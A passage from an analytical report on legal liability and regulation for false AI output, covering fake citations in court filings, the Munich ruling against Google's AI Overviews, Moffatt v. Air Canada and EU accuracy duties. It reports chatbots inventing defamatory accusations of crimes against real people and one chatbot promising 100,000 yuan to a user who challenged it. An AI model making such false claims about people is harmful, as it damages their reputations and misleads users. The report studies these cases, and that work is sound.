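The kinds of error have also changed. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. Of the 2,203 matters in the Charlotin database when Demir used it, 933 involved a real authority that didn't support the point it was cited for. Lawyers may have learned to check that a case exists without reading it, which would mean that sanctions had changed their behaviour, but only where checking is easiest. Models with web search would produce the same pattern without any change in lawyers' behaviour.

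A penalty deters a lawyer only if the expected cost of not checking exceeds the cost of checking. Suppose one in five unchecked filings contains a fake, a court punishes one fake in ten, and the penalty is the median $3,000. The expected penalty for not checking is

0.2 × 0.1 × $3,000 = $60

If checking ten citations takes an hour that the lawyer could bill at $300, the fine alone doesn't make checking worthwhile. The fine would have to reach $15,000, or courts would have to punish half of all fake citations instead of a tenth. Lawyers have a stronger incentive to check than the fine alone provides, because they also risk their reputation, their clients and sometimes their licence.

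The expected penalty falls as models improve, to $6 if only one unchecked filing in 50 contains a fake citation. Lawyers then have less reason to check, just as ordinary users do when a chatbot is usually right.

The effect of sanctions also depends on what the filer believes. Pfefferkorn found that in many cases the lawyer hadn't understood that AI tools could produce inaccurate results. A larger fine won't deter someone who thinks there is no risk of that. People representing themselves may never have heard of earlier sanctions, and most probably won't be in court often enough to learn from their own.

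Raising the chance of detection may therefore help more than raising fines. Courts increasingly make offenders pay the opponents who exposed the fakes, which gives opponents a reason to check every citation. An Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay their opponents $59,500, according to Bloomberg Government, and Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a similar order in New York. Courts have also begun to admonish lawyers who miss fakes in the other side's filings, as Currier notes. Automatic reference checking could also make fakes easier to detect.

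Some invented citations will still go undetected. An opponent without a lawyer may not check them, and judges can miss them too. Two federal judges had to withdraw their own opinions after lawyers pointed out hallucinated citations in them.

### What reaches the developer

Courts sanction the person who files the document, so sanctions would affect a developer only if lawyers blamed the product and stopped paying for it. The records make it difficult to blame a product, because only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers name a tool. About half of those 117 mention ChatGPT, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers.

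In some cases, nobody is penalized for an invented citation. In Gharavi v. Google, a lawyer's declaration cited a Wisconsin case that didn't exist. The court accepted that the lawyer had relied on Bloomberg Law, a research service, and denied sanctions because the error was neither reckless nor in bad faith, which seems fair to the lawyer.

Companies that sell to lawyers have more to lose than makers of general chatbots, because their customers are paying for reliable research. But even for these companies, the change in marketing that LLRX describes followed a published test, not a court penalty. A free chatbot's developer probably loses very little when a judge warns someone who used it. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson want developers to build citation checks into free models or have weak models decline legal work.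 Court sanctions don't require developers to do either, though people can also try suing developers directly.

### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could draw a random sample of court filings, check every citation, and calculate the share of filings with at least one invented case. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes a similar audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations in papers from 2025. An audit like this includes errors that nobody had caught, so researchers wouldn't mistake better detection for an increase in fakes.

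Researchers could isolate the effect of a rule by comparing the change in invented citations in Florida filings after the state's verification requirement took effect with the change in similar states over the same months. Better models should affect all of these states, so a larger fall in Florida would suggest that the rule helped. Researchers could test sanctions in the same way, by comparing courts where a judge had just imposed a heavy, well-publicised penalty with courts where no judge had.

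If the share of filings with a fake citation fell from 1% to 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 filings from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the change. They should also include filings from before 2022, because people make citation errors without AI. Liu and colleagues found more than ten such errors in briefs that lawyers had written before chatbots were available.

Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal to require courts to report AI-related sanctions to a central office. This would improve the count of sanctions but would still miss fake citations that nobody caught.

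The audit would also need access to commercial legal databases, because a study that relied only on CourtListener, the main free collection of American opinions, could count real but obscure cases as invented. In their tests, Liu and colleagues found 132 genuine citations that returned no result there.

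## The Munich ruling on Google and liability for false answers

When a lawyer files an invented citation, the court usually punishes the lawyer, not the model's developer. In May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I held the developer responsible instead, ordering Google to stop making false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026). Google both builds the model and runs the search page, so the order applied to a firm that could fix the fault.

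### What Google's summaries claimed

The first claimant is a publishing house with 12 brands that sells its books and magazines through an online shop, Verlagshaus24. The second is a subsidiary that publishes on technology and history. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for a scam.

On 20 January 2026, that search produced an Overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It accused the shop of luring customers into subscription traps, withholding digital content they had paid for, and changing its name to avoid identification. Six days later, the same search produced a different Overview, which added an allegation of unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after supposed phone calls.

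The system had mixed up the publishers with other companies. The first source it listed, a law firm's warning about one of those companies, didn't mention the publishers. But some of the other accusations resembled real complaints. Google showed the court customer reviews that described undelivered subscriptions and poor service.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address, so the lawyers resubmitted the complaint through Google's online form. A search on 10 February still produced similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, the Overview had changed and included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

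The injunction forbids Google from repeating eight claims about the publishing house and seven about the subsidiary. Google can be fined up to €250,000 for each violation, but the injunction awards no damages.

### Why the court treated the summary as Google's own statement

German law treats a search engine that lists links as an indirect participant in what the linked pages say. Under a 2018 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, the search engine has to act only when someone reports an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule should protect AI Overviews, since they summarise other people's pages.

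The Munich court disagreed because the Overviews had their own wording and structure, including a list of the scam's typical features and advice on what to do about it. The court gave more weight to the fact that some claims appeared on none of the linked pages, and so could only be Google's.

The court also thought the practical reasons for the 2018 rule no longer applied. A search engine can't investigate every page it links to, and the web would be unusable without search engines. But Google can compare an Overview with its source pages without contacting anyone, and people can find things online without Overviews. That comparison would have caught the invented connection between the companies, though it wouldn't catch a false accusation that an Overview repeats accurately from a source page.

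The court also asked whom the publishers could sue if not Google. The law firm had written nothing about them. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, a company harmed by a less obvious falsehood would have no remedy against anyone.

Google also argued that users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can check the links. The court replied that people who make a false statement remain liable for it even if readers could disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers when readers see only the front page, and to short teasers on websites. An Overview makes sense on its own, so most users have no reason to read further. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

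The experiment by Yazan and colleagues supports the court here, since participants rarely opened the chatbot's own links. Someone looking up a publisher also has little reason to check an accusation against it, because they lose little if the accusation is false.

The court found no hint in the Overviews that they might be unreliable. Overviews now end with a small grey note that "AI responses may include mistakes", according to *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, an analysis by the German law firm TCI Law. It is unclear from the judgment whether the note was there in January. TCI Law doubts that such an inconspicuous note would restore the older protection, and suggests a prominent warning at the top.

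### What the publishers had to prove

To get this kind of injunction in Germany, the publishers didn't have to show that they had lost money or that Google had been careless. Google had to show that the factual accusations that could seriously damage the publishers' reputation were true, and reviews by unknown customers weren't enough. The publishers did supply an affidavit that they had no connection with the other companies. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, it came from the German publishers' and booksellers' association.

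The publishers lost on two points. The court considered the claim that they worked with a debt collector too harmless to shift the burden of proof, and they hadn't shown that it was false. The court also refused to ban the claim that the publishers sold subscriptions in a dubious way and collected debts, holding that neither Overview contained it. Yet the last line of the first Overview, which the judgment reproduces, uses almost exactly those words about the shop. This looks like an oversight by the court.

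The ruling may not require Google to prevent such errors in advance. The court left open whether the duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had already complained. If later courts adopt that limit, Google will have a strong reason to respond to complaints but a weaker one to reduce errors that nobody reports.

### The appeal and the other German rulings

Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). A spokesperson also told Connor that the vast majority of Overviews are accurate. Independent tests have found error rates consistent with that claim, but overall accuracy does not help a company that an Overview gets wrong. In The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*, Google describes the problem as "specific and narrow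 errors" and not a fault in how Overviews work.

Google had one month to appeal to the Higher Regional Court, and TCI Law, writing later, didn't know whether it had. The ruling is provisional, and full proceedings may follow. German procedure doesn't allow a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, in injunction proceedings like these, so that court will probably address the question first in another case. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* identifies a likely one, a May 2026 ruling from Hamm under unfair competition law.

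Vetrugno sees German courts converging on liability for false AI answers. In September 2025, a Hamburg court applied the law on reputation to a claim that a chatbot had made up. The same month, a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a false Google AI Overview could be unlawful, but it dismissed the case because the Overview in question wasn't false.

Four days after the Munich ruling, in a decision Vetrugno doesn't mention, a Berlin court rejected a perfume company's claim that AI answers infringed its trade marks by listing cheap imitations (LG Berlin II, 2026). The court found that the search company did not steer the content of the answers and only provided the technical means for presenting other people's content. That finding is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's view that Google alone controls the algorithms.

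The legal questions were different, however. A trade mark claim requires the defendant to use the mark in its own commercial communication. The perfume comparisons also came from other websites, while the worst claims in the Munich case did not come from any website. The Decoder expects Google to cite the Berlin ruling in its appeal, but a court could follow both rulings.

### When a chatbot makes a promise

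A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided Moffatt v. Air Canada in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had used the airline's chatbot after his grandmother died, and it wrote that a traveller could buy a ticket and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. The page it linked to said that the airline didn't give this discount after travel.

To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and had argued that the correct rule was available through the link. The tribunal rejected both arguments, since a customer has no reason to think that one part of a company's website is less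 reliable than another.

The conversation took place in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably a simpler program than today's language models. The reasoning would apply equally to a newer chatbot.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result in a case about a general-purpose chatbot. In 2025, a user asked about a university and got wrong information about its campus. When the user objected, the chatbot offered 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong and suggested suing in that court. The user sued for 9,999 yuan and lost.

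The court held that a chatbot isn't a legal person and can't make a binding promise, and that the company had not made the promise through it. It also classified the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove fault, harm and a causal link. The user had not shown a loss, and the company's warnings and technical steps to reduce errors counted in its favour.

Differences between the two cases help explain why their results differ. Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares, so a customer could reasonably assume that the airline vouched for the answer. A chatbot that answers questions about everything can't create the same expectation, especially when it offers 100,000 yuan to a user who disagrees with it. Moffatt also had a receipt showing what the mistake had cost.

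### American defamation suits

Walters v. OpenAI shows that such a claim can be much harder to win in the United States. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the group's money. Riehl soon established that this was false and never published it.

In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on several independent grounds. Riehl hadn't believed the statement, and because of ChatGPT's warnings, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken it as fact. As a public figure, Walters had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The court found that Walters hadn't shown even negligence, since OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and warned users about those that remained. Walters also admitted suffering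 no actual loss.

The warning therefore helped OpenAI, although Google's similar argument about links failed in Munich. The outcomes differed partly because the Georgia court considered one sceptical journalist, while the Munich court considered the ordinary search user. Someone who believed a false answer and acted on it would have a better case than Walters.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may be closer to that position. It sued Google in March 2025 after an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River claims that customers cancelled contracts because of this and is seeking more than $100 million. It still has to prove that the Overview caused the cancellations.

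The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over its models' false statements that he had committed serious crimes. He had earlier sued Meta over similar claims. That case ended without a ruling on who was responsible, because Meta settled in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI.

American developers may have a further defence in Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, say it is unclear whether the law covers invented statements, because the training data comes from other people but the invented statements don't. The Munich court emphasised that the claims appeared on no linked page, which would fit the argument that Section 230 doesn't protect developers from liability for them.

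### What the EU's new product liability rules cover

All these cases concern money or reputation. The revised EU Product Liability Directive deals mainly with physical harm, and it applies to products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026. Product liability is strict, so an injured person doesn't have to prove the producer was careless. The revision explicitly extends it to software and AI systems.

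The claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. This can be very difficult with a language model, so the Directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence and lets them presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A developer can be liable for a defect it introduces in a later update.

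Companies can't exclude this liability in their terms of service. A warning may still affect how much safety people are entitled to expect from a product, but listing possible errors doesn't by itself make a defective product safe.

The Directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of harm:

| False output | Resulting harm | Is this kind of harm covered? |
|---|---|---|
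| A diagnostic tool invents a finding, and a patient has a needless operation | Physical injury | Yes |
| A chatbot gives wrong wiring instructions, and the user's home burns down | Damage to private property | Yes |
| A search summary calls a publisher a scam | Damage to a company's reputation | No |
| An airline's chatbot invents a refund rule | Financial loss alone | No |
| A chatbot invents a court case, and a lawyer pays a fine | Financial loss alone | No |

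It also covers medically recognised psychological harm and loss of private data. Other laws, such as contract or defamation law, can still apply to the last three rows. Data protection law has its own accuracy rule, but the Munich publishers couldn't use it because that law protects only individuals.

Even claims in the first two rows aren't certain to succeed, because the Directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's top court ruled similarly under the old rules, holding that wrong advice didn't make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper in that case had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction.

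If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer could argue that only the information was wrong. The injured person could reply that the product is software, and that software is defective if it invents medical advice. Courts will have to decide when the injured person's argument holds, but it seems stronger for a diagnostic tool, whose purpose is to give correct medical answers, than for a general chatbot.

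The EU also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in a wider range of cases, but later withdrew it. False statements that cause only financial or reputational harm therefore remain mostly a matter for national law.

### Should the doctor or the developer pay?

When a professional's reliance on a tool causes harm, a court could make either the professional or the developer pay. De Chiara and colleagues compare the two rules in a mathematical model. A doctor choosing between an operation and a safe standard drug can illustrate it.

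The operation is worth V to the doctor, and the drug is worth 0. For a share q of patients, the operation causes harm H, and the doctor loses d in reputation and distress. The doctor can use a diagnostic tool, which is reliable with probability p. Otherwise it hallucinates and gives random advice, which is right half the time. Checking the advice lowers the doctor's payoff by k and exposes a hallucination with probability m.

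Suppose V = $10,000, H = $90,000, d = $10,000, q = 0.4, k = $1,000 and m = 0.8. If the doctor is liable, following a hallucinated recommendation to operate has an expected value of

V − q(H + d) = $10,000 − 0.4 × $100,000 = −$30,000

Catching a hallucination therefore saves the doctor $30,000. A check costs $1,000 and catches 80% of hallucinations, so it is worthwhile if more than about 4.2% of recommendations to operate are hallucinations. The share stays above that level until the tool's reliability, p, reaches 95%.

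If the developer is liable, the same recommendation is worth V − qd = $10,000 − $4,000 = $6,000 to the doctor. The doctor gains from following it even when it is a hallucination, so they have no reason to check it.

Doctors who care more about their patients or their reputation behave differently. The table shows the range in which each doctor would check a recommendation to operate. Below that range the doctor would choose the drug, and above it they would operate without checking.

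| Doctor's own cost of harming a patient (d) | Doctor is liable | Developer is liable |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Checks if p is between 39% and 95% | Never checks |
| $40,000 | Checks if p is between 47% and 96% | Checks if p is between 17% and 76% |

De Chiara and colleagues prove that the doctor's choices are socially efficient when the doctor is liable. When the developer is liable, the second doctor checks too little if the tool is between 76% and 96% reliable. If the tool is between 17% and 47% reliable, this doctor checks too much and sometimes operates when the drug would be the better choice.

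The case for developer liability is that it encourages developers to improve the tool. In the model, doctors can't observe how much a developer has invested in accuracy, so the developer can't charge more for a more accurate tool. If the doctor pays for all the harm, the developer has no reason to invest.

If the developer pays and the doctor doesn't check, each extra percentage point of reliability saves the developer 0.01 × qH/2, or $180 per patient. The formula divides by two because a hallucinating tool recommends the operation half the time. The developer will invest until a further improvement costs more than it saves.

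### Why the better rule can change

When the first doctor uses a tool that is 60% reliable, about 16 patients in 1,000 suffer harm if the doctor is liable and checks. If the developer is liable instead, the doctor stops checking and the number rises to 80. The developer would have to raise the tool's reliability to 92% to bring the number back to 16.

If the tool is already 97% reliable, the doctor doesn't check under either rule, and about six patients in 1,000 suffer harm. Making the developer liable then doesn't reduce checking, and it gives the developer a reason to reduce the harm further. De Chiara and colleagues therefore conclude that the best rule may change as the technology improves.

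A more reliable tool can also make patients worse off. Suppose the developer is liable and the second doctor uses a tool that is 75% reliable. The doctor checks, and about 10 patients in 1,000 suffer harm. If reliability rises to 77%, the doctor stops checking and the number harmed rises to 46.

Better checking can have a similar drawback. When a doctor catches 80% of hallucinations, the developer pays for only the remaining 20%, so an extra percentage point of reliability saves it $36 per patient instead of $180. If doctors catch 90%, the saving falls to $18. Better checking still protects patients directly, but the developer will invest less in reliability, which can cancel part of the benefit.

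A third rule would make the developer liable if the doctor had checked, and the doctor liable if not. De Chiara and colleagues find that this further narrows the range of cases in which ordinary doctor liability is best. But a court would need to know whether the doctor had really checked, and a record that someone clicked "confirm" would be poor evidence.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that buyers can't observe accuracy. Hospitals can run their own tests, and rankings such as AA-Omniscience publish error rates, so developers may be able to charge more for a more accurate tool even if they aren't liable. De Chiara and colleagues cite Hay and Spier, who found that making users liable can be enough when users can see how much a manufacturer invests in safety and can afford to pay for the harm. Ontario's purchase of AI medical scribes suggests that being able to see errors isn't always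 enough in practice, because the purchasing agency saw them and gave them little weight.

The model also assumes that whoever is liable pays for all the harm. If only one injured patient in ten received compensation, the developer's saving from an extra percentage point of reliability would fall from $180 to $18. Neither rule would have much effect on harms that patients rarely trace to a tool.

### Has liability changed a product?

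There is little evidence that liability has made any model confabulate less. Google's Overviews about the publishers changed before the Munich court ruled, so the ruling can't have caused the change. TCI Law infers that Google was able to act after the lawyers' letter. Google told the court that machine learning had revised the text, which leaves it unclear whether anyone at Google intervened. The court still saw a risk of repetition because nobody could rule out the algorithms producing the old claims again.

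Air Canada's chatbot disappeared from the airline's website around the time of the Moffatt ruling. But the airline had told Moffatt long before then that it would update the chatbot, and removing it doesn't show that the airline learned to make a more reliable one.

Developers have sometimes done more than correct a single answer, even without a court order. In late 2025, Google withdrew its Gemma model from AI Studio, a website for software developers, after US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Google still offered the model through other channels. Blackburn has influence over technology law, so it's hard to tell how much the fear of a lawsuit mattered.

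OpenAI appears to have made the clearest change in response to legal threats. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue because ChatGPT had falsely said he had been convicted of taking part in a bribery scandal that he had helped expose. By late 2024, users had found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write Hood's name. It did the same for several other people, including a law professor about whom it had invented a harassment allegation. OpenAI didn't explain each case, but legal complaints are the most likely reason for at least some.

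The filter prevented new false claims about Hood, including ones nobody had reported. It also blocked true statements and affected everyone else called Brian Hood. TCI Law fears that developers could go further and avoid liability by stopping their models from writing anything negative about a person or company. A user who asked whether a suspicious email was a scam would then get no useful answer, even if it was one.

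## Accuracy duties in European law

Most liability claims begin after a false answer has done damage. European data protection law, the AI Act and European consumer law also contain duties that apply earlier. A regulator could in principle use these duties to make a developer reduce errors in general, without waiting for a victim who can prove a loss.

### False statements about people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. Personal data means any information about an identifiable living person. Under Article 5(1)(d), organisations must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking into account what they use the data for. Someone who finds an error can ask for a correction and, if the organisation refuses, complain to a data protection authority without showing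 any loss. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so it doesn't cover errors such as an invented drug dose or building regulation. It therefore covers only a small part of confabulation, though that part includes some of the most damaging errors.

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has brought two complaints against OpenAI about such errors. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure who asked ChatGPT for their own birthday and repeatedly got wrong answers. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the data, saying correction wasn't possible. OpenAI's researchers later used birthdays as their main example of facts that a model can't work out from patterns.

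The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, was much more serious. ChatGPT had falsely stated that a Norwegian man murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. It gave the man's full name and mixed the invented crime with details that resembled his real life. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the statement and adjust the model to stop it producing inaccurate results.

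It isn't settled whether the GDPR applies to every statement like this. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, asks whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data, and suggests that the answer depends on whether it looks factual or fictional. If a user asks for a crime story about a neighbour, nobody should read the result as a claim about the neighbour. The Norwegian case seems much clearer, because the user asked a factual question and ChatGPT presented the answer as fact. The law must still cover some false statements, because otherwise there would never be any inaccurate personal data to correct.

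### Correcting a model that has no record to correct

The right to correction works well for a bank's customer file, where a clerk can find the wrong date and replace it, but a language model has no such file. OpenAI explained part of the problem in a separate case about access to data, described in the *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) from Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The Commission usually takes the lead on OpenAI because the company's European subsidiary is in Dublin.

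A person in the Netherlands asked for a copy of all the personal data OpenAI had used to train its models. OpenAI replied that its training data has no index by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, and found no match for this person's, but such a search would miss other mentions of the person. It offered to filter the person's verified data out of future training.

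Even a perfect index wouldn't have solved the problem in the Norwegian case, because presumably no document accused the man of murder. The model produced the accusation when it answered, so deleting one answer doesn't stop it from making the accusation again. OpenAI could block the man's name, as it apparently did with Brian Hood's, but that would have the same drawbacks.

Abstention would be a better fix. The Austrian complaint was that ChatGPT gave wrong dates when it could have told the user that it lacked the information. A developer can therefore comply without teaching the model the correct dates, by training it to decline questions about people on whom it has little information. Research on training rewards has shown that developers can make models abstain far more often, so "every reasonable step" arguably includes doing so. The model would then refuse some questions unnecessarily,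 including some about people whose birthdays it could have given correctly.

### Complaints without decisions

The Irish authority was still handling the Norwegian complaint in October 2026, almost 19 months after noyb filed it, Jansen reported. The Austrian complaint had also led to no published decision by March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Poland's authority received a similar complaint from the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik about invented biographical details.

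Only Italy had issued a final decision about the period when ChatGPT launched. Its data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, and a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. The violations that the Cross-Border Data Forum lists concerned the legal basis for training, information for users, a data breach and age checks, so the decision wouldn't have established what the duty of accuracy requires even if the court had upheld it.

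Regulators have got developers to change their products without fining them. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, and within weeks OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check. This shows that a developer will act quickly when it could lose a national market. But these changes are easier than reducing errors, and an official can confirm each one by opening the app.

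Slow procedures and rare fines weaken the incentive further. The Dutch access case took just over 19 months from complaint to formal closure. The person had said they were still dissatisfied, but didn't reply when the Irish authority asked whether OpenAI's latest answer resolved the matter, so the authority treated the complaint as withdrawn. noyb's *Data Protection Day* calculates that only 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities end in a fine. noyb campaigns for tougher enforcement, and many complaints may not deserve a fine, but a developer would still have reason to discount the GDPR's large maximum penalties.

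### The AI Act's "appropriate" accuracy

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has an accuracy rule that isn't limited to statements about people. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. This rule doesn't apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates, and the examples below come from the National Law Review (2026).

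| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems (Annex III) | AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement or critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| Systems built into regulated products (Annex I) | AI in medical devices or machinery | 2 August 2028 |

Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, not on how often it errs. A tool that helps a judge research the law is high-risk under Annex III, but the same tool sold to a lawyer generally isn't. Google's AI Overviews and ordinary chatbots aren't high-risk either. Most of the errors described above, including those in the Munich publishers' and Deloitte cases, would therefore not have breached Article 15 even if it had been in force.

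The Act doesn't specify a numerical threshold for "appropriate" accuracy. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which measures it used. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks but doesn't have to impose one. For now, providers can largely choose the measures by which they will be judged.

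The choice of accuracy measure can change the result a great deal. Suppose a recruitment tool summarises CVs, each summary makes 20 claims, and 1% of claims are invented. The provider could truthfully declare 99% accuracy per claim. But if the errors are independent, about 18% of applicants would have at least one invented claim in their summary, so accuracy per applicant would be about 82%. An employer comparing two tools needs both providers to report the same measure.

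### How a standard could make the duty testable

Harmonised standards are supposed to fill this gap. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and following them is voluntary. But a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. An authority that disagreed would have to rebut that presumption, which gives companies a strong reason to follow the standard. The 2026 delay was meant partly to give the standards committee time to finish, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

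For the recruitment tool, a useful standard would have to specify at least what counts as an invented claim, which CVs to test, whether to count claims or applicants, and how to treat a summary that leaves something blank. It would also need a maximum error rate, or a rule for setting one. Without a maximum, a provider could measure its errors carefully, report a very high rate and still argue that the tool's accuracy was appropriate.

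*Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no check on whether a system's accuracy, error rates and limits are documented. An auditor can answer that easily, but a tool with an 18% error rate and one with a 1% error rate would both pass if their documentation were complete. Documentation may still help buyers who take it into account, though Ontario hardly did so when it approved AI medical scribes. A legal maximum error rate would apply whether or not buyers considered accuracy.

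Legal scholars and computer scientists are still working out how to measure the qualities that the EU's AI Act requires. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tries to connect two of the Act's other requirements, resilience to disruptions and resilience to attacks, with existing machine learning research. Confabulation is even harder to measure because the researchers who study it have not agreed on a definition.

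### What developers of general models owe

The Act also covers providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, wherever they are based. These providers have to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, but none of these duties sets a required level of accuracy. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) notes that the July amendments didn't postpone them.

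Providers of the most capable models also have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to things like public health, safety or fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so ordinary confabulation is at most a minor concern, although millions of false medical answers could arguably qualify as a systemic risk.

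Article 15 could still put some indirect pressure on these developers, who can retrain their models. A company that builds a high-risk recruitment tool on someone else's model will need to know how often that model invents things, and might choose a different one if the supplier won't provide good data. The pressure would be much weaker if every supplier refused to provide such data, or if the tool's maker could meet the duty by adding its own checks.

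### Italy's warning labels

Italy's competition authority used an older law, the country's consumer code, which prohibits companies from misleading customers, including by leaving out information they need. In 2025 the authority investigated whether the French developer Mistral, DeepSeek and the Turkish company behind the NOVA AI app had told users clearly enough about hallucinations. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced in April that it had closed all three cases without finding a violation, after the companies made binding commitments.

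| Company | Warnings | Other commitments |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Permanent notice in Italian under the chat box and another at sign-up, with an extra one on medical, legal and financial answers | Terms of use in Italian, and work to reduce hallucinations |
| Mistral | Permanent notice in Italian on the website and in the app | Clearer terms of use, and the whole website in Italian |
| NOVA AI | Permanent notice in Italian | A clear explanation that the app only gives access to other companies' chatbots |

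DeepSeek used to tell users, in English, that its output was "for reference only". It now tells them in Italian that answers may contain errors and that they should always check their accuracy, which is an improvement for people who don't read English. Mistral had argued that everyone already knows AI systems hallucinate and that its help pages explained this. In its decision on Mistral, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) accepted warnings and translations without a promise to reduce errors.

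DeepSeek made an unusual promise to filter its training data, train its models further with specialised questions and answers, and prioritise authoritative sources when a model searches the web. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) welcomed this, but considered that the warnings alone were enough to address its original concern.

DeepSeek had 120 days to report that it had carried out its commitments, and it risks a fine of between €10,000 and €10 million if it doesn't. Repeated failures could lead to its business being suspended for up to 30 days. This constraint is well designed for the notices, because anyone can check whether they are on the screen. But the promise to reduce hallucinations has no starting figure, target or agreed test, so the authority would find it hard to prove that DeepSeek had broken it. DeepSeek also told the authority that it was already improving its training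 data and using retrieval, so the promise may add little to what it was already doing.

Warnings have only a small effect on what people believe, as seen in the experiment with GPT-3.5 answers, and they can help a company defend itself in court. A better notice could therefore shift responsibility from the developer to the user without reducing the model's errors.

The DeepSeek case also set off a dispute between two Italian regulators. The communications authority, AGCom, argued that DeepSeek works like a search engine and so falls under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which AGCom enforces in Italy. The competition authority disagreed and compared the two by typing "Hi, how are you?" in Italian into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a Dalida song with those words in its title, while DeepSeek replied that it was fine and asked how the user was.

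In August 2026, the European Commission took a view closer to AGCom's and classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine (Heute, *EU greift durch*, 2026). Such services must assess and reduce risks to public health, elections and other public interests, which could include risks from false answers. The compliance deadline was the end of November, so it is too early to look for results.

### A duty to tell the truth

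Existing law imposes no accuracy duty that covers most false answers. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue for a broader duty. They worry less about obvious hallucinations than about "careless speech", which is plausible, confident output containing small errors, oversimplifications, misleading references or bias. One such answer may do little harm, but millions could gradually damage science, education and public knowledge without causing any one person a clear loss to sue over.

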